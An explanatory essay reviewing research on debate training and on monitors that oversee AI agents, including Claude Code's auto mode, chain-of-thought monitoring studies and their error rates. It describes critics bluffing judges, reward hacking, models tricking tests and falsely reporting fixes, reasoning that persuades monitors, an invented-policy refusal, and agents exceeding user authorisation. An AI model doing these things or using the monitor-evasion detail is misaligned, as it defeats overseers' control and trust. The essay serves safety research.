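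The stability matters more than the two points. A developer with no answer key sees only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall, so they can't tell when to stop training to get the 72.6% peak. With a critic, a developer who trained for too long would still have had a model close to its best accuracy.

Some of that stability could come from slower learning. The team cut the learning rate by three-quarters in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. A run without a critic at the same slow pace would help separate the effect of slower learning from that of the critic. Slower learning probably doesn't explain all of the stability, though. When the team played earlier and later versions of the two roles against each other, the generator seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training and the critic after about 25%.

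Simpler changes didn't protect the judge. Asking it to compare two solutions led to faster reward hacking than asking it to grade one. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the subsequent decline steeper. In preliminary runs, debates with an untrained critic did no better than training without a critic.

The team also found that persuasion carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the reward came from true answers, the generator scored much higher on its training problems than on held-out ones, but the gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. The team suggests that a generator may be able to exploit a judge's weakness on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical method works on only some. If so, a few exploitable tasks in a large training set could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

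### Weaker judges and added rebuttals

The team then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to under 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems on its own, so it had to rely more on what the two sides wrote.

With the weakened judge, training without a critic led to reward hacking very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator rebut the critique helped further, bringing accuracy nearly to the level reached with the standard judge and a critic alone. The rebuttal did not help with the standard judge, much as Elasky and colleagues found with untrained debaters.

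Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The generator responded with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. The improvement may have come mainly from the rebuttals cancelling out some of the critic's false claims.

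### Instructions to mislead

In another set of runs, the team told the generator to give wrong answers and make them convincing. Its accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs, but training raised it to about the same peak, with or without a critic. The team's explanation is that the generator learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than defending a wrong answer.

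With the weakened judge and no critic, unlearning the instruction took about 20% of the training. The generator then began to exploit the judge, as it had in the ordinary runs. Adding a critic delayed the exploitation, as it had before.

The team also told the critic to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors, and the judge's MCC was worse as a result, although the generator's accuracy was hardly affected. This is expected given the rewards, since a critic loses votes by defending a wrong solution but gains them by discrediting a right one. Only the instruction to defend wrong solutions therefore conflicted with its reward.

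Instructing a model to mislead is a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead in earlier training might not stop so easily. The team leaves testing such a model to future work.

### When the critic persuades the judge

All the successful debate runs limited the length of the critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Most of the solutions the critic defeated must have been right, unless the generator had already become far less accurate. The judge was biased towards longer text, and the critic learned to exploit this. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues say that accuracy collapsed during these runs.

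The rewards explain the collapse. If the judge rejects every solution to a problem, correct and incorrect solutions both score zero. Training then no longer favors the correct ones, and the generator can lose what it had learned.

The game also gives the critic an advantage, because it sees the solution before it writes and can adapt its attack, while the generator has to prepare for any attack. The team now thinks that debate training with current models by default produces a critic that exploits the judge, unless the rules restrict the players.

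The restriction that worked was a word limit on critiques and rebuttals, set at 50, 100 or 150 words. Solutions and private reasoning were not limited. The prompt stated the limit, and the program deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Training progressed similarly under all three limits and reached similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, but the generator's accuracy stayed stable.

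The limits therefore removed the critic's most effective method of persuasion but not its incentive to persuade. They also restricted honest criticism, because an error deep in a long argument may take more than 150 words to explain. A critic that can't explain the error will lose to a wrong solution, and the generator would then earn reward for the errors that are hardest to describe briefly.

Kenton and colleagues partly defend a dishonest critic. They argue that its lies don't matter in themselves, because a developer would keep only the generator's first solution and discard everything else. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible whatever the facts, so the generator has to produce solutions strong enough to withstand the critic's arguments. But they concede that the critic's demands and use of capital letters fell short of this ideal and don't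 inspire confidence.

To test whether the critic could earn its reward honestly, the team held the generator fixed and rewarded the critic according to the true answers. A critic that only had to say whether each solution was right learned to do so reasonably well, but one that had to bring the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The policy model could evidently recognise many errors but had trouble getting the judge to act on them. The judge may have been too resistant to persuasion, or its votes too erratic for the critic to learn from. Either way, the difficulty of winning votes with the truth gives a critic an incentive to try other strategies.

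### An experiment in which the critic's bluffs spread

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy also rose in that work, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and this reward hacking worsened during training.

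A generator can improve even as its judge becomes less reliable. In the third column of the table of invented figures, the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 3% of wrong ones. It makes far more mistakes than before, but the generator is still more likely to be rewarded for a right solution than for a wrong one. The generator stops learning only if that difference disappears, as it does when the critic wins every time.

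The DeepMind team thinks the spurious criticisms arose because the experiment by Wells and colleagues was too easy. The policy model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems and tell right solutions from wrong ones. The team believes this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting its chain of thought to 768 tokens. In the DeepMind experiment, the policy model still had a lot to learn in both roles.

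This makes some sense, because harder problems give training more true criticisms to reinforce. If 95 of 100 solutions are right, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most five times, and to win more often it has to claim errors in correct solutions. If 70 are right, it can win up to 30 times honestly.

But difficulty can't be the full explanation, because the DeepMind critic also dominated the game on hard problems when it could write at length. Even with 30 wrong solutions to attack, it could gain more from the 70 right ones. The word limit is a more direct explanation for the better behaviour of the later runs. The two studies also differ in their models, their problems and how they updated the policy model's weights, so neither explanation has been tested in isolation. One way to separate the two explanations would be to train on easy problems with a strict word limit.

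Carro and colleagues, who review both studies, call debate a promising way to train models but consider the exploitation of judges an open problem. More elaborate rules have not yet solved it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on reasoning tasks with long inputs and checkable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory, but its assumptions failed in practice, including that each player finds something close to its best reply.

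### Tasks without checkable answers

The DeepMind team chose mathematics because an answer key makes reward hacking visible. Developers need judges most for work that has no answer key, such as open-ended research, summaries of long documents and decisions that involve competing values. A judge can often test a mathematical argument by solving the problem itself, but it can't do this for questions of taste or values. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges would find it much harder to tell plausible or flattering arguments from sound ones on those questions. Elasky and colleagues also warn against assuming that their results on code and logic extend to less clear-cut tasks.

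Mathematics may have made debate harder in one respect. The judge had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. Even after a critic exposed a real flaw, the judge might have to work out the answer alone. If the judge were marking the reasoning itself, one clear flaw could be enough to settle the verdict.

Length is a more serious obstacle. An agent's record of a single task can run to millions of tokens, according to Kenton and colleagues. A 150-word limit that suits a competition problem may be too short for a critic to describe what went wrong halfway through such a record, but a looser limit would give the critic more room to overwhelm the judge.

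For tasks without an answer key, the team suggests training with a small judge and scoring the results with a stronger judge that is kept out of training. Liu and colleagues used that arrangement, and their stronger judge gave high scores to a policy model that refused its tasks by citing an invented usage policy. A debate experiment with such a judge could miss the same kind of failure unless people also read the outputs.

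Debate also depends on both players trying to win. The generator and critic in this study share one set of weights, so a model already disposed to deceive its overseers could use both roles together to mislead the judge. The team assumes that training starts before a model is misaligned enough to do this, and that competing rewards will keep the two roles opposed. Experiments with a prompted generator and a mathematics answer key don't test that assumption.

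## Deployed systems that limit what the monitor reads

If developers can't stop an agent's account of its work from swaying a judge, they can withhold the account from the judge. Anthropic took this approach in Claude Code's auto mode, introduced in March 2026. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose, so the agent can't talk the monitor into approving an action. But other researchers have found that monitors often catch more misbehavior when they can read an agent's reasoning.

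### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Most of the agent's actions in Claude Code never reach the monitor. The agent can read and search files without review because these actions change nothing. At launch, it could also edit files inside the user's project without review, and the user could inspect these edits with version control. The monitor reviewed all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

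Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous. It may do more than the user wanted while trying to help, misjudge how much an action will affect, obey an instruction planted in a file or web page, or pursue an aim of its own. Anthropic tuned the monitor to the first two because its internal tests had produced real examples of them. In one, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

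The monitor works in two stages, both of which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. In the first stage, the model reads the input and immediately answers yes or no on whether to block the action. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the model reads the same input again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Reasoning is slow and expensive, so Anthropic uses it only on actions that the first stage flags.

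| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage stops 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, and the second releases all but about 40 of them. But the second stage also releases 39 of the synthetic leaks that the first stage stops. The first stage misses another 18, so 57 leaks get through in total.

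The second stage therefore makes the monitor more lenient, but it also seems to make it better at distinguishing overreaching actions from ordinary ones. The signal detection formulas, applied to the ordinary actions and the real overreaching ones, give a decision criterion that falls from about 0.1 to −0.8 and a discriminability that rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. Most of the instructions that Cai and colleagues gave their image judges changed only the criterion. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of action come from different sources and few of the actions are overreaching.

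A low false rejection rate matters because dangerous actions are presumably rare. If 100 of 100,000 reviewed actions overreached, the full monitor would stop 83 of them, along with about 400 of the 99,900 ordinary actions, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. The first stage alone would stop about 8,500 ordinary actions, and the agent would spend much of its time looking for other ways to do permitted work.

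### What 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. (The exact count is uncertain. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so the published rates may be averages of several runs.)

With nine misses, the standard error is

√(0.173 × 0.827 ÷ 52) = 0.052,

or about five percentage points. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30%. The monitor might miss one overreaching action in 11 or nearly one in three. The 1,000 synthetic leaks give a much narrower interval, about 4.4 to 7.3%, but Anthropic generated them, and they may not resemble the mistakes that agents make in real sessions.

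More cases of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not remove a possible bias. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any overreaching action that nobody noticed. If the monitor tends to miss the same actions that people miss, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

### Persuasion, length and consent

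Anthropic says it removed the agent's prose so that the monitor would judge the agent's actions rather than its descriptions of them. It also removed tool results, to keep instructions planted in files and web pages away from the monitor. Without those results, if the agent deletes a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up.

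Anthropic also tested the monitor with other inputs on its examples of overreaching actions. The monitor performed worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic reports the direction of these differences but not their size.

The result is consistent with agents persuading monitors to approve their actions, but the length of the input could also explain it. Anthropic added two kinds of text at once, and both made the input longer. A monitor may overlook a dangerous command because it has thousands of words of file contents to read, even if none of them are persuasive. Anthropic suggests both causes, saying that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to frame its actions. Separating the causes would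 require adding the agent's messages and the tool results one at a time and comparing each with neutral text of the same length. Cai and colleagues did something similar with their vacuous explanations.

The small test set also makes it hard to rule out chance. Suppose four verdicts changed with the longer input, all from catches to misses. If the longer input had no real effect, four changed verdicts would still all go the same way one time in eight.

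The version that reads only tool calls shows why a lower miss rate isn't always an improvement. A monitor that doesn't know what the user asked for has little reason to think a risky action is authorised, so it blocks more authorised actions as well as more unauthorised ones. Seeing the user's messages makes it more lenient, which is usually appropriate.

They also cause most of its known errors. Anthropic examined the monitor's misses and found that in most of them it had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't asked it to overwrite the code's history, but the monitor sometimes took such a remark as permission. It also sometimes took approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found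 no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Removing the agent's prose can't prevent these errors, because the misleading text comes from the user, who wrote it honestly. Although the overseen model isn't persuading the monitor, the failure resembles that of a judge reading a plausible explanation, because the monitor finds apparent support and doesn't check whether it applies.

### What the monitor reads now

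The current monitor reads more than the original one did. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, it reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple look-ups) and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also runs a status check on the project and shows the monitor what the command might destroy. The agent doesn't write the result of that check, so the result is closer to the "attested" evidence in Sun and colleagues' work than to the agent's own claims.

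The rule against reading agents' prose has exceptions when an agent delegates part of its work to another agent, called a subagent. The monitor reads the task description before the subagent starts and the subagent's final report when it finishes. The first check is necessary because the subagent gets its instructions from the first agent instead of a user, so every task looks authorised from inside its session. If the monitor objects to the finished work, the first agent still receives the report, with a warning attached. A misleading report could therefore prevent a warning, but it couldn't by itself get a blocked command approved.

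Anthropic describes these inputs only for the requests that Claude Code sends to the monitor. In many sessions, a server now reviews the agent's actions instead. Anthropic doesn't document what the server reads, so users of those sessions can't assume that the agent's reasoning is hidden from the monitor.

According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a general request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite shared history, but a request that names that exact action does. An approval normally covers one action. If the user sets a condition, such as waiting for a review, the agent can't lift the restriction by deciding for itself that the condition has been met. Some rules hold whatever the user says, including a built-in one against sending private data outside the user's environment.

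These rules address the most common cause of the misses Anthropic examined. They may have lowered the miss rate, but the results Anthropic published in August 2026 do not include a new miss rate for real overreaching actions.

Anthropic has also changed what happens when a session reaches the limit on repeated blocks. Interactive sessions still pause for the user. Runs without a user used to end at that point, but now the agent keeps working, although the blocked action doesn't run. The limit therefore no longer caps the number of attempts in those runs, and repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one gets through.

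### Tests since the launch

The August results accompanied the decision to make auto mode the default on several plans. Anthropic wanted to know whether the monitor was at least as safe as a typical user. By then, users were approving 97% of permission requests.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the monitor blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed. Their refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests.

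The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas most of the real misses Anthropic examined involved judging what the user had agreed to. The experiment gives good reason to prefer the monitor to a person who approves requests out of habit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

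Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and because users choose their mode, differences between users or tasks could account for some of the gap.

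Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After the first round, Anthropic gave the monitor more context, mainly about who could see a repository, the state of the code and how to handle different kinds of data. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. More text can evidently help a monitor when it gives facts about the environment rather than the agent's description of them.

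An independent test gave a much worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Agents working on these requests took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation (95% confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4%).

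Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which the monitor didn't review. But among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. On these requests, it was therefore about as likely to block a permitted action as an overreaching one.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their figure and Anthropic's 17% to the different workloads and don't treat the two as contradictory. They deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and Anthropic had already warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the monitor might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear. The monitor made these errors without reading the agent's prose. Withholding that prose removes one source of error, but the monitor still has to work out what the user meant, which is hard.

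### The case for reading the chain of thought

An agent's reasoning can also reveal its misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues report tests at OpenAI of how well a monitor could detect particular properties of a model's behaviour. They scored each monitor by multiplying the share of target behaviour it detected by the share of other behaviour it correctly did not flag. A monitor that detects 80% of target behaviour and wrongly flags 10% of other behaviour scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

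The main monitor, GPT-5, did much better when it read only the chain of thought than when it read only the actions, and it generally did best when it read everything. But reading the chain of thought doesn't always help. In one set of evaluations, the monitored model had to complete a coding task that was impossible to do honestly. In one run, it openly discussed in its reasoning how to trick the tests, which gave the monitor clear evidence. In another, it tricked the tests and told the user that it had made the fix, without mentioning anything improper in its reasoning.

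This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's comparison. The "actions" in the OpenAI tests included tool results and the model's final answer, so that monitor read prose and outside text that auto mode removes. In many of the tests, the monitor also had to judge why a model had done something, such as whether a hint in a question had influenced its answer. An answer of "D" looks the same whether the model worked it out or copied it from the hint, so only the reasoning can show which happened. Auto mode's monitor instead compares an action with a request.

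METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a closer comparison in January 2026. Its agents had to complete a second, hidden task while working on the one described to the monitor. METR set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, then measured how many of the successful hidden tasks the monitor caught.

| Agent | Caught without the reasoning | Caught with the reasoning |
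|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

These figures include METR's July 2026 corrections. The gain for Claude may be smaller because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught it often from its actions. The percentages are imprecise because the test used only six main tasks and nine hidden ones, and about six innocent runs determined each threshold.

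More importantly, METR didn't try to get the agents to conceal their reasoning. An agent that plans its hidden task in writing comes close to confessing to the monitor. The results show how much a monitor can learn from candid reasoning, but not what would happen if the reasoning argued in the agent's favor.

### Reasoning that excuses the action

Training can produce such reasoning without anyone asking for it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer certain kinds of answers; one copy learned to recommend an immediate payoff over a larger, later one. They then gave that copy written principles that required the opposite and told it to reason about them before answering.

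As training progressed, the models broke the principles more often and wrote more reasoning that twisted the principles to fit the answer. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning. It may accurately describe how the model reached its answer, because that process may itself have been biased. Honest reasoning may therefore still be unsafe for a monitor to read.

The monitor was an untrained copy of the same small model, and it judged each answer with and without the reasoning. In a growing number of cases, it correctly identified a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. With a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, this happened in at most two of about 60 cases at any point in training.

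That count covers only the cases in which the reasoning misled the monitor. It omits any violations the monitor missed when it read only the answer but caught when it also read the reasoning, so it doesn't measure the net effect. The researchers also told most of the models to name the answer they thought was correct before going through the principles, which may have encouraged them to argue for that answer. In a version without that step, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

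A monitor can also excuse misbehaviour that a model openly admits. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. In one example, the model wrote that it had relied on the cue, and the monitor judged this a reasonable use of the information provided. Monitors more often made the opposite error, flagging models that had mentioned a cue and then resisted it. Longer explanations made monitors less likely to miss real misbehaviour, which counts against a general rule that less text is better.

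*Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring* reports that giving a monitor access to an agent's reasoning raised its approval of forbidden actions by 9.5% on average. Adding a fact-checker from another model family reduced approval by up to 45%.

The main comparisons differ in what the monitor read before the researchers added anything, so it is risky to draw a single conclusion from them about letting monitors read an agent's reasoning.

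| Source | Monitor's input at the start | Text added | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User's messages and tool calls | Agent's messages and tool results | Worse |
| Guan and colleagues | Tool calls, tool results and final answer | Chain of thought | Better |
| METR | Actions and outputs | Chain of thought, full or summarised | Better |
| Howe and Carroll | Written principles and final answer | Chain of thought | Small monitor misled more often as training went on; stronger monitor rarely misled |

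The monitor's strength explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. In the British government test of GPT-6 Astra, the monitor was a more recent model and still missed far more violations when it read the full chain of thought. The content of the reasoning also seems to matter, because reading an agent's plan helps the monitor but reading its justification for the plan may not. Developers can't easily predict which an agent will write.

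Anthropic's comparison also concerns a different kind of text. An agent writes its messages for a reader, and training normally rewards messages that readers like. The model uses its chain of thought to solve the problem, so it has less reason to make that text persuasive unless training rewards it for looking good.

### Keeping the reasoning honest

Developers therefore have some control over how useful the chain of thought will be to a monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI described hiding the chain of thought from the graders that score its models during training, in order to keep the reasoning honest. This also prevents the reasoning from persuading those graders, but a model could still persuade them with its final answer.

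Guan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this kind of restraint. If the reward doesn't depend directly on the style or content of the chain of thought, training gives the model no incentive to leave out or disguise information that a monitor would want. To see what happens otherwise, they rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became far shorter, some only a single filler word, and a monitor could learn much less from them. A second model, penalised only for mentioning three topics, became slightly harder to monitor on one of 13 evaluations.

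Hiding a model's reasoning from graders doesn't remove every pressure on it. Rewards for a good final answer can affect the reasoning that precedes it, and length limits encourage the model to compress what it writes. Developers can also expose the reasoning to the reward by accident, as Anthropic did. Guan and colleagues followed two large training runs at OpenAI and found that the models were easier to monitor at the end than at the start, although one became noticeably harder to monitor for part of the run. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so the earlier results may not hold for newer models.

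Auto mode withholds the agent's prose from a monitor in deployment. This is compatible with OpenAI's practice of withholding the chain of thought from graders in training. If graders never see the reasoning, it is more likely to be candid when a separate monitor reads it.

### What this means for trusted monitors

An operator needs to know a trusted monitor's error rates to decide how much protection it gives against an untrusted model. Researchers usually measure these rates on cooperative agents, which aren't trying to get past the monitor. Anthropic's 52 overreaching actions came from agents of this kind. At launch, Anthropic said it didn't see agents pursuing their own aims in practice, so it had no real cases of such agents on which to test the monitor.

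Persuasion makes a monitor's errors systematic, and an average can hide systematic errors. Suppose that a tenth of dangerous actions come with a kind of justification that the monitor believes 90% of the time, and that it misses 9% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.17,

or 17%. A cooperative agent, which uses that kind of justification only when it happens to, gets 17% of its dangerous actions through. An agent that always uses it gets 90% through. The monitor is the same in both cases, and a test on the cooperative agent would give no warning.

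The second agent doesn't need to know anything about the monitor. Liu and colleagues found that when training teaches a model to write text that one judge rates highly, another judge may rate it highly too. Guan and colleagues mention a few cases from OpenAI's training runs in which text in an agent's final response fooled the company's monitors, though it appeared to be meant for a reward model. An operator who trusts a measured error rate is therefore assuming that the agent's behavior hasn't changed since the measurement, and further training can change it.

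A reasoning-blind monitor avoids the part of this problem that comes from prose, because the second agent in the example couldn't gain from a justification that the monitor never saw. The measured error rate still might not carry over, since an untrusted agent could choose different actions from a cooperative one. The untrusted agent also writes the commands that the monitor reads, so removing its prose reduces its influence over the monitor but doesn't eliminate it.

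Withholding the reasoning may also hurt a weak monitor more than a strong one. When METR's monitors couldn't read the reasoning, agents tended to escape detection more often when their capability exceeded the monitor's by more. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor got better at overseeing a strong agent as it used more computation, and that it improved faster if it could read the chain of thought. Operators whose monitors are much weaker than their agents most need the extra information, but those monitors may also be the easiest to mislead, if Howe and Carroll's results with a small monitor are typical.

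One way to resolve this conflict is to use two monitors, one that reads the user's request and the agent's actions and another that reads the reasoning. Anthropic describes the two approaches as complementary. A model that hides its intentions may still attempt an action that breaks a rule, which the first monitor could catch. The second could catch a model whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals its purpose.

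How the operator combines the verdicts matters as much as what each monitor reads. If a single model reads everything and gives one verdict, a persuasive justification can keep it from flagging an action it would otherwise have flagged. This happened to Howe and Carroll's small monitor. If one model judges the action, another judges the reasoning, and either can stop the action, the model that reads the reasoning can add an alarm but can't cancel the other model's.

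Suppose the action monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary ones, while the reasoning monitor misses 20% and wrongly blocks 5%. If their misses are independent, only 3.4% of dangerous actions get past both. If the reasoning monitor also misses everything the action monitor misses, 17% do. Together, they could wrongly block up to 5.4% of ordinary actions, more than 13 times as many as the action monitor alone. An operator would probably have a person or a slower model review the actions the reasoning monitor flags instead of blocking them all.

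Nobody yet knows which of the two miss rates is closer to that of real systems. Guan and colleagues suggest measuring how much the errors of monitors with different inputs overlap, then combining monitors whose errors don't overlap. Two monitors built on the same model could misread the user's consent in the same way, even if one of them never sees the agent's reasoning.
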